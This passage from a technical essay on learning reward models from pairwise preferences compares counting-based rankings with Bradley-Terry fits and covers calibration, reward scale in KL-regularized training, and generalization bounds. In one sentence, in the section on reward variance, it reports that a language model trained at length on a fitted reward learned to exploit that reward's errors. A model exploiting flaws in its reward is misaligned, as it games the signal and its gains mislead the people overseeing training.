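Here w is the list of weights, x_c the response's features and s_c its slack. Enough slack can produce any order, so the method looks for the smallest total. It starts from the majority verdicts. If they contain a cycle, it removes a feedback arc set, found by sorting responses by their number of majority losses, which never removes a unanimous pair. A linear program then minimizes

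|s₁| + |s₂| + … + |sₘ|

while requiring the winner of each remaining pair to score at least a small margin η above the loser. Every weight must lie between −1 and 1. The resulting scores satisfy both requirements, and the total slack measures how far the preferences are from anything a linear reward could produce at that margin.

New responses have no slack, however, so they can be scored only with the weights, and minimizing slack can give poor weights. In one example from the paper, four responses have a single feature with values −3, −2, −1 and 60, and one person ranks them third, second, fourth and first, respectively. Minimizing slack gives a slightly negative weight, because a positive one would give the response at 60 a huge score that would take a lot of slack to correct. The negative weight reverses four of the six pairs, while a positive one would reverse only two.

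The researchers therefore add a count of the pairs that the weights get wrong without slack:

minimize total slack + λ × (number of pairs where w·(x_a − x_b) < η)

where a is the majority's choice in each pair and b the other response. With a large enough λ, this integer program finds the weights with the fewest violations, counting a gap smaller than η as a violation. Each pair counts once whether the vote was 3 to 2 or 5 to 0, so this is closer to Slater's rule than to Kemeny's. Since solving it exactly is too slow, the researchers replace the count with the shortfall max(0, η − w·(x_a − x_b)), which is the hinge loss. In the four-response example, this relaxed version with λ = 30 finds a positive weight and reverses only two pairs.

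They tested the method on data from the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind project in which groups of five people ranked four AI-written statements about a political question. They sampled 500 questions and their 2,000 statements, and used a language model to turn each question and statement into 768 features. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each method's weights ordered against the group, without any slack.

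| Method | All pairs | Unanimous pairs | Other majority pairs | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum slack | 1.59 | 0.65 | 1.91 | 309 |
| Slack plus hinge loss | 1.39 | 0.44 | 1.72 | 722 |
| Linear Bradley-Terry | 17.51 | 2.24 | 22.71 | 2,979 |

The difference between 1.39 and 17.51 percent is large, but both figures come from the same pairs that the researchers used to fit the weights. Neither the paper nor its appendix reports a test on new questions. The four statements in each question give three independent feature differences, so 256 questions give 768 differences, and 768 weights could usually reproduce any rankings of them, even random ones. With 500 questions there are still only about twice as many differences as weights, so the weights could fit a lot of noise.

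The appendix repeats the test on 500 questions after compressing the features. The new method's advantage shrinks, which makes overfitting look more likely.

| Features | All pairs, slack plus hinge | All pairs, Bradley-Terry | Unanimous pairs, slack plus hinge | Unanimous pairs, Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 23.48 | 25.71 | 9.26 | 8.34 |
| 200 | 22.12 | 24.40 | 8.44 | 6.70 |
| 250 | 20.60 | 23.91 | 8.04 | 6.29 |
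| 500 | 13.31 | 20.50 | 5.07 | 3.34 |
| 768 | 1.39 | 17.51 | 0.44 | 2.24 |

With 150 features, the methods differ by about two percentage points. With 150 to 500 features, Bradley-Terry reverses fewer unanimous pairs, although protecting those pairs was one of the new method's main aims. This is probably because Bradley-Terry uses all five labels, so a 5 to 0 vote affects the fit more than a 3 to 2 vote, while the hinge loss gives both the same weight.

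The comparison may also be unfair to Bradley-Terry. The researchers limited its weights to between −1 and 1 and stopped its solver after at most 100 steps. A logistic regression on at most 3,000 pairs normally takes seconds, so the 2,979 seconds it took here suggests that the solver was a poor choice and may have stopped before reaching the best fit. The measure also favors the new method, which directly penalizes contradicting the majority, while Bradley-Terry is fitted to match how many people chose each statement.

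## Checking probabilities and the scale of the reward

A reward can put most pairs of answers in the right order and still be badly wrong about how strongly people prefer one answer to the other. This doesn't matter if the reward is only used to pick the best answer, but it does when a decision depends on a probability, or when the reward is used to train a language model, because larger gaps between rewards then change the model more.

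### Why counting gives no probabilities

Because the agreement count depends only on the order, scores of 3, 2 and 1 for three answers get the same count as scores of 300, 2 and 1. The logistic curve would turn the gap between the top two answers into a 73 percent preference with the first set of scores and near certainty with the second, so the size of a gap fitted by counting doesn't measure how strong the preference is. In the integer program, that size depends largely on the minimum gap δ and the bound B, which the analyst chose to make the solver work.

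The symmetric losses that resist flipped labels have the same weakness. Suppose people prefer one option with probability p, and the fit can set the score gap g freely. The average loss is then

p × ℓ(g) + (1 − p) × (K − ℓ(g)) = (2p − 1) × ℓ(g) + (1 − p) × K

If p is above one half, the best gap is the one that minimizes ℓ(g). It doesn't depend on p, so a 51 percent preference and a 99 percent preference get the same gap. Nishimori and colleagues point out that an analyst can recover probabilities from the logistic, squared and exponential losses, but not from the hinge loss or any symmetric loss.

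### Losses that reward honest probabilities

A scoring rule sets the penalty for a predicted probability once the label is known. The rule is proper if predicting the true probability gives the lowest average penalty. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the label. It is proper, and fitting a Bradley-Terry model minimizes it. The Brier score, also proper, is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if people preferred the option and 0 if they didn't. For a true probability p and a prediction q, the average Brier score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when q equals p.

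The table gives average penalties when people prefer one option 70 percent of the time. The sigmoid loss is one minus the probability given to the label.

| Predicted probability | Log loss | Brier score | Sigmoid loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 70% | 0.611 | 0.210 | 0.420 |
| 90% | 0.765 | 0.250 | 0.340 |
| 99% | 1.389 | 0.294 | 0.304 |

If people prefer one of two options 70 percent of the time, the average log loss and Brier score are lowest when the predicted probability for that option is 70 percent. The average sigmoid loss keeps falling as the prediction rises, so minimizing it favors overconfident predictions.

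The log loss has no upper limit, while the Brier score never exceeds 1. If a reward gives one option a 99.9 percent chance of being preferred and the label contradicts it, the log loss is 6.9 and the Brier score is 0.998. A few wrong labels in the test set can therefore dominate the average log loss, so it is worth reporting both scores.

### How a likelihood fit can still be miscalibrated

A likelihood fit can give wrong probabilities because the model doesn't match how people choose, as with the three responses in the earlier example. Overfitting causes a different error, in which the gaps between scores are too large for new comparisons. Without a penalty on large scores, this error can't be detected from the training data, because the scores already have the scale that best suits the training labels and multiplying them all by a constant can't improve the fit. A strong penalty can instead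 leave the gaps too small.

Probabilities can also become wrong when the data change. A reward fitted to crowd workers' choices may be overconfident about specialists' choices, and one fitted to an old chatbot's answers may give the wrong probabilities for a new chatbot's. Even on the same kind of data, good calibration only means that the probabilities match the labels, including any flipped ones.

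### Measuring calibration

To check a reward, an analyst calculates its predicted probability that people chose the first option in each held-out comparison, groups comparisons with similar predictions, and finds how often people actually chose the first option in each group. A reliability diagram plots this share against the average prediction. Points on the diagonal mean good calibration, and an overconfident reward gives a line flatter than the diagonal.

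If the preferred option is always listed first, the observed share is 100 percent in every group, whatever the reward predicts. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating the uncertainty of reward models, avoids this by counting every pair in both orders. An analyst can instead list the option with the higher score first, since counting the reversed pairs as well would add no information.

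The expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the diagram in one number:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of comparisons in the group) × |observed share − average prediction|

Suppose we test a Bradley-Terry reward on 400 held-out comparisons, which fall into four groups, and every comparison within a group has the same difference in scores. The last column shows a correction explained below.

| Difference in scores | Comparisons | Predicted | Observed | After correction |
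|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 62% | 57% | 56% |
| 1 | 100 | 73% | 61% | 62% |
| 2 | 100 | 88% | 74% | 73% |
| 4 | 100 | 98% | 87% | 88% |

People chose the higher-scored option less often than predicted in every group, by about 5, 12, 14 and 11 points. The ECE is 0.107, so the predictions are off by nearly 11 points on average. In the group with a difference of 1, the log loss is 0.703, which is worse than the 0.693 from predicting 50 percent for every pair, even though the reward orders 61 percent of the pairs correctly.

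If the analyst counts each pair in both orders, predicting 50 percent for every pair gives an ECE of zero, even though such predictions are uninformative. Sampling error raises the ECE, so with 100 comparisons in each group, even perfectly calibrated predictions would have an ECE of about 0.035 on average. The ECE also depends on how the analyst draws the groups, and errors in opposite directions can cancel within a group. The log loss and the Brier score don't need groups, and they also measure how well the reward separates easy pairs from close ones.

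### Correcting the probabilities

Temperature scaling divides every score by a single number, the temperature, chosen to minimize log loss on held-out comparisons. In the example, the best temperature is 2.05. It reduces the ECE from 0.107 to about 0.010, the log loss from 0.644 to 0.578 and the Brier score from 0.210 to 0.197. Accuracy stays at 70 percent because dividing by a positive number doesn't change the order of the scores. The corrected figures slightly overstate the improvement because they come from the same 400 comparisons that set the temperature. A fair test needs comparisons that the analyst did not use to fit the reward or choose the temperature.

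Isotonic regression, the averaging method that Kallus used to estimate the link function, allows any curve that never falls as the difference in scores grows. Here the shares already rise, so the corrected probabilities are 57, 61, 74 and 87 percent. This method can repair a wrongly shaped curve, which temperature scaling can't, but it needs more data. If people happen to agree with the reward on all the pairs with the largest score differences, it predicts 100 percent agreement for similar pairs.

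Temperature scaling has another advantage when the reward will train a model, because it still gives each answer a single score. Isotonic regression corrects the probability for each pair of answers, and there may be no set of scores whose differences reproduce all the corrected probabilities.

Both corrections treat a familiar pair and an unfamiliar pair alike if their score differences are the same. Averaging the predictions of several plausible rewards can give the two pairs different probabilities. If one reward puts an answer ahead by 3 and another puts it behind by 1, their average probability is 61 percent, while the average difference of 1 would give 73 percent. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, used this approach, sampling many reward networks for simulated control tasks. To reduce the computation needed for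 sampling, they estimated the uncertainty in a small set of weight combinations instead of in every weight of the network. They report calibration as good as or better than that of the other Bayesian methods they tested.

### Adding probabilities to a counting fit

The same corrections work on a reward fitted by counting. An analyst calculates the score difference for each held-out comparison and fits a temperature or an isotonic curve. The arbitrary overall scale no longer matters, because multiplying all the weights by ten makes the best temperature ten times higher.

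Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, did something similar with scores that didn't come from a likelihood fit. They had eight AI judges grade pairs of chatbot answers from 1 to 10 on six criteria, and averaged the six differences in grade. When they kept only the winner of each comparison and fitted Bradley-Terry to rank 55 chatbots, the rankings closely matched those from human votes, with rank correlations from 0.87 to 0.98. But on the Elo scale used in chess, the ratings were off by an average of 27.5 to 63.4 points, depending on the judge. With an error of 63 points, a chatbot in an even match would be predicted to have a 59 percent chance of winning.

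The ratings of strong chatbots were generally too high and those of weak ones too low, so the scale was stretched. Kargi and Salinas attribute this to counting a 9 to 8 win the same as an 8 to 2 win. They then used one fitted temperature to convert each judge's score difference into a probability, and used those probabilities in place of wins and losses. The average error fell to 17.9 points, enough to predict a 53 percent chance of winning an even match.

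Correcting a reward with a positive temperature doesn't change which answer it scores higher, so the correction can't fix a wrong order or determine which of several tied rewards is right.

It also can't separate pairs that the scores wrongly treat as similar. Suppose counting scores response A slightly above B, and both far above C. A rising curve then can't predict that A is less likely than B to beat C, although A won only 6 of its 10 comparisons with C and B won all 10. Isotonic regression therefore averages the two results and predicts 80 percent for both. The log-likelihood is −16.74, almost the same as Bradley-Terry's −16.79, even though the two methods rank different responses first. The calibration also looks perfect, because 16 of the 20 predictions made at 80 percent came true. But the prediction is 20 points too high for A against C and 20 points too low for B against C.

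### How well calibrated are reward models?

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, measured calibration on RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which a reward model scores four answers to a prompt and only one of them is correct. They tested the models on its leaderboard that developers had trained with Bradley-Terry. To get the probability that an answer is best, they used the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two options by dividing the exponential of one score by the sum over all four. (The paper prints this formula without the exponentials, but raw scores can be negative, so this is probably a slip in notation.)

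More accurate reward models were usually better calibrated. The correlation was strongest for questions about safety and about whether an answer stays on topic, and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that a small error can make a mathematical answer completely wrong, so a reward model's confidence is a less reliable sign that it has picked the correct one.

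These results don't show whether a reward model's probabilities for pairs are right. Thies and colleagues prove that a model can be calibrated for pairs but not for the best of four, or the reverse. The benchmark also always counts the correct answer as the winner, while reward models learn from people's choices. If people choose the correct answer only 70 percent of the time, a reward model that predicts that rate exactly will look underconfident on the benchmark.

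The same paper also reports a more direct test of what happens when one score per option has to explain every pair. In one dataset, 170 people had ranked six German political parties, and in the other, 602 people had rated 15 films. A separate classifier for each pair gave well-calibrated preference probabilities. Calibration became poor only when those probabilities were converted into one score per option, so the restriction to single scores caused the error.

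*RewardUQ* reports fairly good calibration for pairs. It trained reward models on UltraFeedback and tested them on the original RewardBench. For Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, the ECE was below 0.1 with all four uncertainty methods. The smaller models gave most pairs a probability near 50 percent and were slightly overconfident about the rest. But *RewardUQ* chose its training settings partly by requiring an ECE below 0.05 on other UltraFeedback comparisons, so reward models trained without such a check may do worse.

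### Winning comparisons and happening often

Some systems use comparisons to learn how likely an event is, rather than which event people prefer. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can go badly wrong. A language world model predicts in words what will happen after an action. In the paper's simulation, a robot arm pushes a cube past an object it mustn't touch, and the push can end in 12 ways. The researchers calculated the true probability of each outcome by running 80 combinations of friction, delay and position error.

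They first trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to predict these probabilities. On new layouts, its estimate of the chance of an accident was off by only 2.4 percentage points on average. They then trained it further on comparisons. In each comparison, a judge saw two possible outcomes and picked the one closer to what had happened. They fitted the verdicts with Bradley-Terry, using the model's probability for each outcome as that outcome's strength. This training moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that occurred in none of the 80 runs.

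To see why, suppose a cube always ends up on the left or the right, each half the time, and never in the middle. When left is compared with middle, left wins if the cube goes left, and middle wins if it goes right, because middle is closer to where the cube ended up. The middle therefore wins half of its comparisons with either side, and left and right also split theirs evenly. Bradley-Terry gives all three outcomes the same strength, so it predicts that the cube will end up in the middle a third of the time, and more comparisons would not correct this error.

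Before running Bradley-Terry training, Shi and colleagues calculated where it would end, and the trained model came close to that prediction. The comparisons contained the right information, since training on the same labels with a likelihood that accounted for the judge's rule left less than 1 percentage point of probability on outcomes that never occurred.

The most likely outcome was still right about as often as before, so the errors were mostly in the probabilities. A robot that rejected pushes when their predicted accident risk was above a fixed threshold wrongly rejected 13 percent of them, up from 1.7 percent. Choosing a new threshold removed the loss, but this required the true accident rates, which the comparisons were supposed to replace. Four of the 12 outcomes were physically impossible, and all four counted as accidents. Without them, about 29 percentage points of probability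 still moved to outcomes that didn't occur, but decisions were only slightly worse. The study covers one small model and one simulated task. It also doesn't show that Bradley-Terry predicts comparisons badly, since its predictions for the comparisons in the left and right example are exactly right.

### When the size of a gap matters

When a reward trains a language model, the developer usually maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is the model before this training. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models times a chosen strength. The best possible result gives each answer the probability

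reference probability × exp(reward / penalty strength) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Z cancels when we compare two answers, so training multiplies the odds between them by exp(difference in rewards / penalty strength). If that ratio is 1, the odds rise by a factor of 2.7. If it is 3, they rise by a factor of 20, and two answers that were equally likely become 95 percent and 5 percent.

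Suppose people prefer one answer to another 70 percent of the time and the reward is perfectly calibrated. If the two answers start out equally likely, a penalty strength of 1 leaves them at 70 and 30 percent. With a strength of 0.1, the value that Nishimori and colleagues used in their language-model tests, the odds become about 4,800 to 1, and the less popular answer almost disappears.

Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty strength, so developers can adjust the penalty to compensate for a wrong overall scale, but not for reward gaps that are too large on some pairs and too small on others.

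Large gaps between rewards also make mistakes more harmful. Suppose a model gives a good answer 49.5 percent of the time, a mediocre one 49.5 percent and a terrible one 1 percent, and their rewards are 2, 1 and 10. If we draw pairs of different answers from this model, the reward orders 96 percent of them correctly. But with a penalty strength of 1, the trained model gives the terrible answer 98 percent of the time. If the terrible answer's reward were 2.5 instead of 10, the reward's accuracy would be the same, but the trained model would give that answer only 2.4 percent of the time.

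### What the right order guarantees

Nishimori and colleagues prove that if a fitted reward ranks all answers in the correct order, the best model for that reward has a higher average true reward than the reference model, however wrong the gaps between its scores are. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many answers, that the reference model gives each a nonzero probability, and that at least two differ in true reward.

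The proof uses the number by which training multiplies each answer's probability. Under the reference model, these multipliers average 1. The change in average true reward is therefore

average of (true reward × multiplier) − average of true reward

which is the covariance between the true reward and the multiplier. If we draw any two answers, the one with the higher true reward also has the higher fitted reward, and so the higher multiplier. The two quantities rise together, which makes the covariance positive.

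This result and the earlier ones on calibrated losses mean that counting agreements can be enough to improve a model if labels are unlimited, the reward is flexible and majorities match the true reward. But the improved model can still fall far short of the best result. Suppose a model gives three answers equally often, with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the penalty strength is 1. Every reward in the table ranks these answers correctly.

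| Rewards used in training | Resulting shares | Average true reward | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.02, 0.01, 0 | 34%, 33%, 33% | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 2, 1.9, 0 | 49%, 44%, 7% | 1.42 | 1.22 |
| 2, 1, 0 (true rewards) | 67%, 24%, 9% | 1.58 | 1.31 |
| 20, 10, 0 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 2.00 | 0.90 |

Training barely changes the model when the gaps between rewards are tiny. When the gaps are ten times too large, the average true reward is the highest of all, as the theorem allows, but the result after subtracting the penalty is worse than with no training. Always giving the best answer is fine if the developer wanted the penalty only to guard against errors in the reward, but the training has failed if the penalty was meant to keep the answers varied.

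Real rewards also put some answers in the wrong order, so the theorem's main condition never holds exactly. The covariance formula still applies, so some mistakes are harmless as long as higher multipliers go mostly to better answers. But a single large mistake can make the covariance negative, as with the terrible answer that had a reward of 10.

### Why equally accurate rewards train differently

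The theorem describes the end of training, which developers may never reach. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how quickly a language model reaches it. The usual training method, policy gradient, samples answers and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If the model's usual answers all have nearly the same reward, it has almost nothing to learn from.

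The relevant measure is the variance of the rewards across answers sampled from the model. Razin and colleagues prove that as this variance shrinks, the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as one over the variance's cube root. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time they prove ten times longer. They also prove that a reward that ranks every pair of answers correctly can train a model arbitrarily slowly, while one that ranks almost every pair wrong trains it quickly if it gives one good answer a very high score.

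Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies the variance by 100, so the researchers first put all rewards on a common scale. This doesn't remove the problem, because a reward can still give scores of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 to the answers a model usually writes and use the rest of the scale for answers the model almost never writes.

In the experiments, the researchers took the true rewards from an existing reward model. They trained five Bradley-Terry rewards on different mixtures of answers from UltraFeedback and from the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model they were going to train. They also made a reward that put answers in the correct order but with very small gaps between their scores. The table shows four of the rewards they compared.

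| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, trained on Pythia's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Bradley-Terry, trained on UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Correct order, small gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The reward with the correct order and small gaps improved the model more slowly than less accurate rewards did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the fitted rewards even raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's answers. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. These correlations come from only a few rewards, one of which the researchers designed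 to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, so the negative correlation is weak evidence about typical reward models.

High variance helps only if the reward is accurate enough. In a second experiment with public reward models, training on the one with the highest variance raised that model's reward the most, but the reward model was inaccurate and the true reward didn't rise to match. With longer training on a fitted reward, the true reward leveled off sooner and sometimes fell, because the model being trained learned to exploit errors in the fitted reward.

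The best public reward model also differed between language models, since a reward that clearly separates one model's answers may give another model's answers nearly equal scores. Before training, a developer can sample answers from the language model, put the candidate rewards on a common scale, and compare their variance and accuracy on those answers.

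## Which method predicts new comparisons better

Counting agreements and fitting a likelihood both learn from wrong labels, so we need to compare how much accuracy each loses on new comparisons. A common objection to counting agreements is that it overfits. It picks, out of all possible orders, the one that matches the most labels, including wrong ones, so some of those matches are luck that won't carry over to new comparisons.

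### Fitting coin tosses

Suppose someone compares three items, once per pair, by tossing a coin. There are eight equally likely results. In six, some order of the items agrees with all three labels. In the other two, the labels form a cycle, and the best order agrees with only two labels. On average the best order agrees with (6 × 3 + 2 × 2)/8 = 2.75 of the three labels, or 91.7 percent, but it predicts new coin tosses correctly only 50 percent of the time.

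If coin tosses decided all ten labels for each pair of three responses, the best order would agree with 61.5 percent of the labels on average. In the earlier example, which also had three responses, the best order agreed with 22 of 30 labels, or 73 percent. Coin tosses would produce agreement at least that high about 4.6 percent of the time. So those labels probably contain some real preferences, but much of the gap between 50 and 73 percent could be luck.

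Adding items also reduces the effect. If coin tosses decide one comparison for every pair of 100 items, ranking the items by wins agrees with about 56 percent of the labels. The best order, meaning the one that agrees with the most labels, matches more of them, but on average no more than 69 percent. Joel Spencer and Wenceslas Fernandez de la Vega proved that for n items, the number of labels the best order matches beyond half grows as n^1.5. The number of pairs grows as n², so this excess shrinks as a share of the labels, in proportion to 1/√n.

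Rewards calculated from features can fit noise too. Thomas Cover proved in 1965 that a weighted sum of 20 features can fit 40 random labels perfectly half the time, if the feature differences follow no special pattern.

Bradley-Terry without a penalty does no better on the three items. In the six results that form an order, the gaps between its scores grow without limit, so it predicts every new label with certainty. Half of those labels contradict it, which makes its log loss infinite. Counting has the same problem if the analyst uses the share of violations as the flip rate, since an order with no violations gives a flip rate of zero. With a penalty of λ = 1, Bradley-Terry predicts 64 percent for neighboring items and 77 percent for the top item against the bottom one. Averaged over all the results, including the two cyclic ones, its log loss on new tosses is 0.756, slightly worse than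 the 0.693 from always predicting 50 percent.

Noise can also look like a convincing ranking in real data. In *A physical model for efficient ranking in networks*, De Bacco, Larremore and Moore (2017) studied records of which Asian elephants dominated which. They found a ranking that only a few interactions violated. To test it, they repeatedly reversed interactions at random and measured how well their ranking method, SpringRank, fitted each shuffled version. The real data didn't fit significantly better than the shuffled data (p > 0.4), so the hierarchy may not exist. An analyst can check a counting fit the same way, by replacing the labels with coin tosses, refitting, and comparing the agreement counts.

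### How far training and test error can differ

Learning theory limits how much luck can help. Take one reward, chosen before anyone sees the labels, and m independent comparisons. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its 0-1 ranking loss on those comparisons is at least t below its true loss is at most exp(−2mt²). If the analyst chooses among K rewards, the chance that this happens to any of them is at most K times as large. Setting that chance to 5 percent and solving for t gives

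true loss ≤ training loss + √((ln K + ln 20) / (2m))

for all K rewards at once, with 95 percent confidence. Ustun and Rudin prove this bound for classifiers whose weights come from a finite set. With 20 features and whole-number weights from −10 to 10, K is 21²⁰. The margin is then 18 percentage points with 1,000 comparisons and 5.7 points with 10,000.

The bound depends on how many rewards the analyst could have chosen, not on which loss the analyst used, so a Bradley-Terry fit restricted to the same weights has the same margin. Counting also finds the reward with the lowest training loss, which guarantees that this reward's true loss is within about twice the margin of the lowest true loss in the set. Bradley-Terry has no such guarantee. In the earlier example with answers of three lengths, it agreed with 40 percent of the labels when 60 percent was possible, and more data didn't help.

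Counting may still have a larger gap between training and test loss, because it minimizes training loss and so picks up more agreements that are due to chance. Its test loss isn't necessarily higher, though, since its training loss is lower.

A smaller set of rewards makes the margin smaller. Ustun and Rudin add a penalty for every feature with a nonzero weight. If the penalty is 0.1 per feature, an optimal reward uses at most ten features, because the penalty for eleven would exceed the largest possible 0-1 loss. With 100 candidate features and 10,000 comparisons, this limit cuts the margin from 12 points to less than 6.

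These margins are worst cases, and a real reward usually does better. They also assume that the comparisons are independent, so if 1,000 comparisons come from only 100 prompts, the margin is probably larger than the formula gives.

### Why counting learns weights slowly

Econometricians have worked out how quickly counting's estimates improve with more data by studying Charles Manski's maximum score estimator. In Manski's 1975 model, a person adds up the weighted features of each option, plus an error the analyst can't see, and picks the option with the higher total. As Mukherjee, Banerjee and Ritov explain in *Optimal Linear Discriminators for the Discrete Choice Model in Growing Dimensions* (2019), the estimator is the set of weights with the lowest 0-1 loss.

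Manski's method only requires labelers to pick the better option in each pair more than half the time. If they were careful with short answers and careless with long ones, for example, its weights would still converge to the right ones. A logit, which is Bradley-Terry with a weighted sum of features, can converge to the wrong weights.

Counting learns the weights more slowly. Their error shrinks with the cube root of the number of labels, compared with the square root for a correct logit (see the section on counting). Suppose the weights are off by a small angle h. They then misorder a share of the comparisons roughly proportional to h. These are close calls, where people favor the better option by only a small amount, also roughly proportional to h. The expected loss of agreement is therefore roughly proportional to h².

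Only the misordered comparisons can distinguish these weights from the true ones. With m labels there are about m × h of them, so chance changes the difference in the share of agreements by about √(h/m). The analyst can reliably reject the wrong weights only when h² is larger than this noise, which requires h to be larger than about m^(−1/3). Under the logistic loss, every comparison helps to distinguish the two sets of weights, because every score gap changes a little. The noise is then about h/√m, so h only has to be larger than about m^(−1/2).

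The cube-root rate therefore depends on close calls being nearly coin tosses. If every pair has a flip rate of 20 percent, even the closest pairs favor the better option by 80 to 20, and the expected loss of agreement is proportional to h instead of h². The same calculation then gives an error that shrinks as 1/m, faster than the logit's error. This fits Mukherjee and colleagues' results, in which the estimate improves faster when fewer comparisons have a probability near one half.

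The uncertainty of weights found by counting is also harder to measure. The usual method, the bootstrap, draws new samples from the data, refits the weights to each one and measures how much they vary. Cattaneo, Jansson and Nagasawa (2017), in *Bootstrap-Based Inference for Cube Root Consistent Estimators*, explain why this fails for maximum score. With unlimited data, the agreement count would fall away from its peak along a smooth curve, but the bootstrap replaces that curve with the sample's count, which moves in steps. They restore a smooth curve, estimating its curvature from the data. The ordinary bootstrap still works for the accuracy of a fixed reward on held-out comparisons, because accuracy is an average.

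### Smoothing the count

In 1992, Joel Horowitz proposed a compromise that replaces the 0-or-1 score for each comparison with a smooth curve, which rises from 0 to 1 as the gap goes from negative to positive. The analyst sets the curve's width and makes it narrower as the data grow. A wide curve uses information from more comparisons and reduces noise, but it gives near misses partial credit, which can shift the weights. The sigmoid loss from the section on wrong labels works similarly, with the size of the weights controlling the width.

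The gain depends on how smoothly the choice probabilities change with the gap. If s measures this smoothness, the error shrinks as m^(−s/(2s+1)). Halving the error takes 5.7 times as many labels for s = 2 and 4.8 times as many for s = 4, while counting takes eight times as many and a correct logit takes four. Smoothing never quite reaches the logit's rate, and Gary Chamberlain proved in 1986 that no regular estimator can reach it under Manski's assumption alone.

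*Maximum Score and Non-Smooth M-Estimators with Multiway Dependence* (Chiang and Rafi, 2026) finds an exception when labels aren't independent. Suppose 200 labelers each judge the same 500 pairs. One person's labels all reflect that person's tastes, and the labels on one pair all reflect whatever is unusual about it. If these shared influences are strong enough, the error of every standard method shrinks with the square root of the number of labelers, here the smaller number, even though there are 100,000 labels. Counting's error then shrinks at the same rate as that of a probit, the version of the logit that uses a normal curve. The result requires every person to judge every pair, which few AI datasets come close to. Still, the cube-root rate may matter less when a few labelers supply most of the data.

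### When a logit finds the right weights anyway

A logit can also find the right weights when its curve is wrong. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Root-n Asymptotically Normal Maximum Score Estimation*, give conditions under which any of several smooth losses, including the logistic loss, finds weights proportional to the true ones, with an error that shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Apart from technical requirements, there are two conditions:

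- The chance of preferring an option depends only on the true score gap, and is above one half whenever the gap is positive.
- Among comparisons with the same true score gap, the average of every feature difference is proportional to that gap.

Normal distributions and others with elliptical contours satisfy the condition on features. The proof splits any candidate reward into a part proportional to the true gap and a remainder that averages zero at every gap. The remainder only adds noise to the scores, which raises the average loss because the loss is strictly convex. The best weights therefore have no remainder.

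In the earlier example of four comparisons, Bradley-Terry misordered half the pairs after 20 percent of the labels flipped. Every pair had the same flip rate, so the chance of preferring an answer did depend only on the true gap, which was the difference in correct facts. But the average difference in clarity wasn't proportional to the difference in facts. Preferred answers with one more fact were one point clearer on average, while the preferred answer with 20 more facts was no clearer, so the fit gave clarity too much weight.

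Chatbot answers probably don't satisfy the condition exactly. Features such as length are often skewed, although the difference between two answers drawn from the same chatbot is symmetric around zero. An analyst can roughly check the condition by fitting a reward, grouping comparisons by score gap, and plotting the average difference in each feature against the gap. If a plot bends strongly, the logit's weights may be wrong.

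### Errors in the weights and errors in predictions

Liu and colleagues also compared the methods in simulations with two features. The true errors were logistic, which favored the logit because it was the correct model. The table gives the typical error in the estimated direction of the weights, converted to degrees, over 10,000 runs.

| Distribution of the features | Counting, 250 labels | Counting, 1,000 labels | Logit, 250 labels | Logit, 1,000 labels |
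|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 21.4° | 13.9° | 11.6° | 5.8° |
| t with 5 degrees of freedom | 19.6° | 12.5° | 10.1° | 5.0° |
| Laplace | 23.0° | 14.9° | 12.4° | 6.2° |

With four times as many labels, the logit's error halves, while the error from counting falls by about 35 percent. (The paper reports even lower errors for two other smooth losses. This is surprising, because no regular method should beat a correct logit in large samples, and the logit's figure for normal features is already about as low as theory allows.)

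An error of 21 degrees has little effect on predictions because the weights mostly misorder close comparisons, where new labels would often contradict even the correct order. In the simulation with normal features, the true weights would correctly predict about 70.4 percent of new labels. A rough calculation from the errors in the table suggests that with 250 labels, counting falls short of this by about 0.6 percentage points and the logit by about 0.2. With 1,000 labels, the gaps are about 0.2 and 0.04 points.

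The loss of accuracy is generally proportional to the square of the error in the weights, so it shrinks as m^(−2/3) for counting and 1/m for a correct logit. Someone who wants to know how many words people would trade for one more correct fact needs accurate weights, and has a good reason to prefer the logit if its assumptions seem plausible. The slower rate matters much less if the goal is only to pick the better of two answers. The difference between the methods should be larger with hundreds of features, since both then have more weights to learn from the same labels.

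### Tests on games, animals and universities

Jerdee and Newman ran the broadest held-out test of the counting method on real comparisons, using the same 15 datasets of sports, games and social hierarchies in which they measured luck and depth. For each dataset, they held out a random 20 percent of the results, fitted each model to the rest, and repeated this at least 50 times. Their baseline was Bradley-Terry with a prior that keeps the scores moderate.

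On log-likelihood, the minimum violations ranking was usually much worse than the paper's own model with luck and depth. The exception was the hyenas, whose hierarchy is very steep. On accuracy, it was comparable to the other models and sometimes better. One would expect this pattern from a method that gives every pair the same flip rate.

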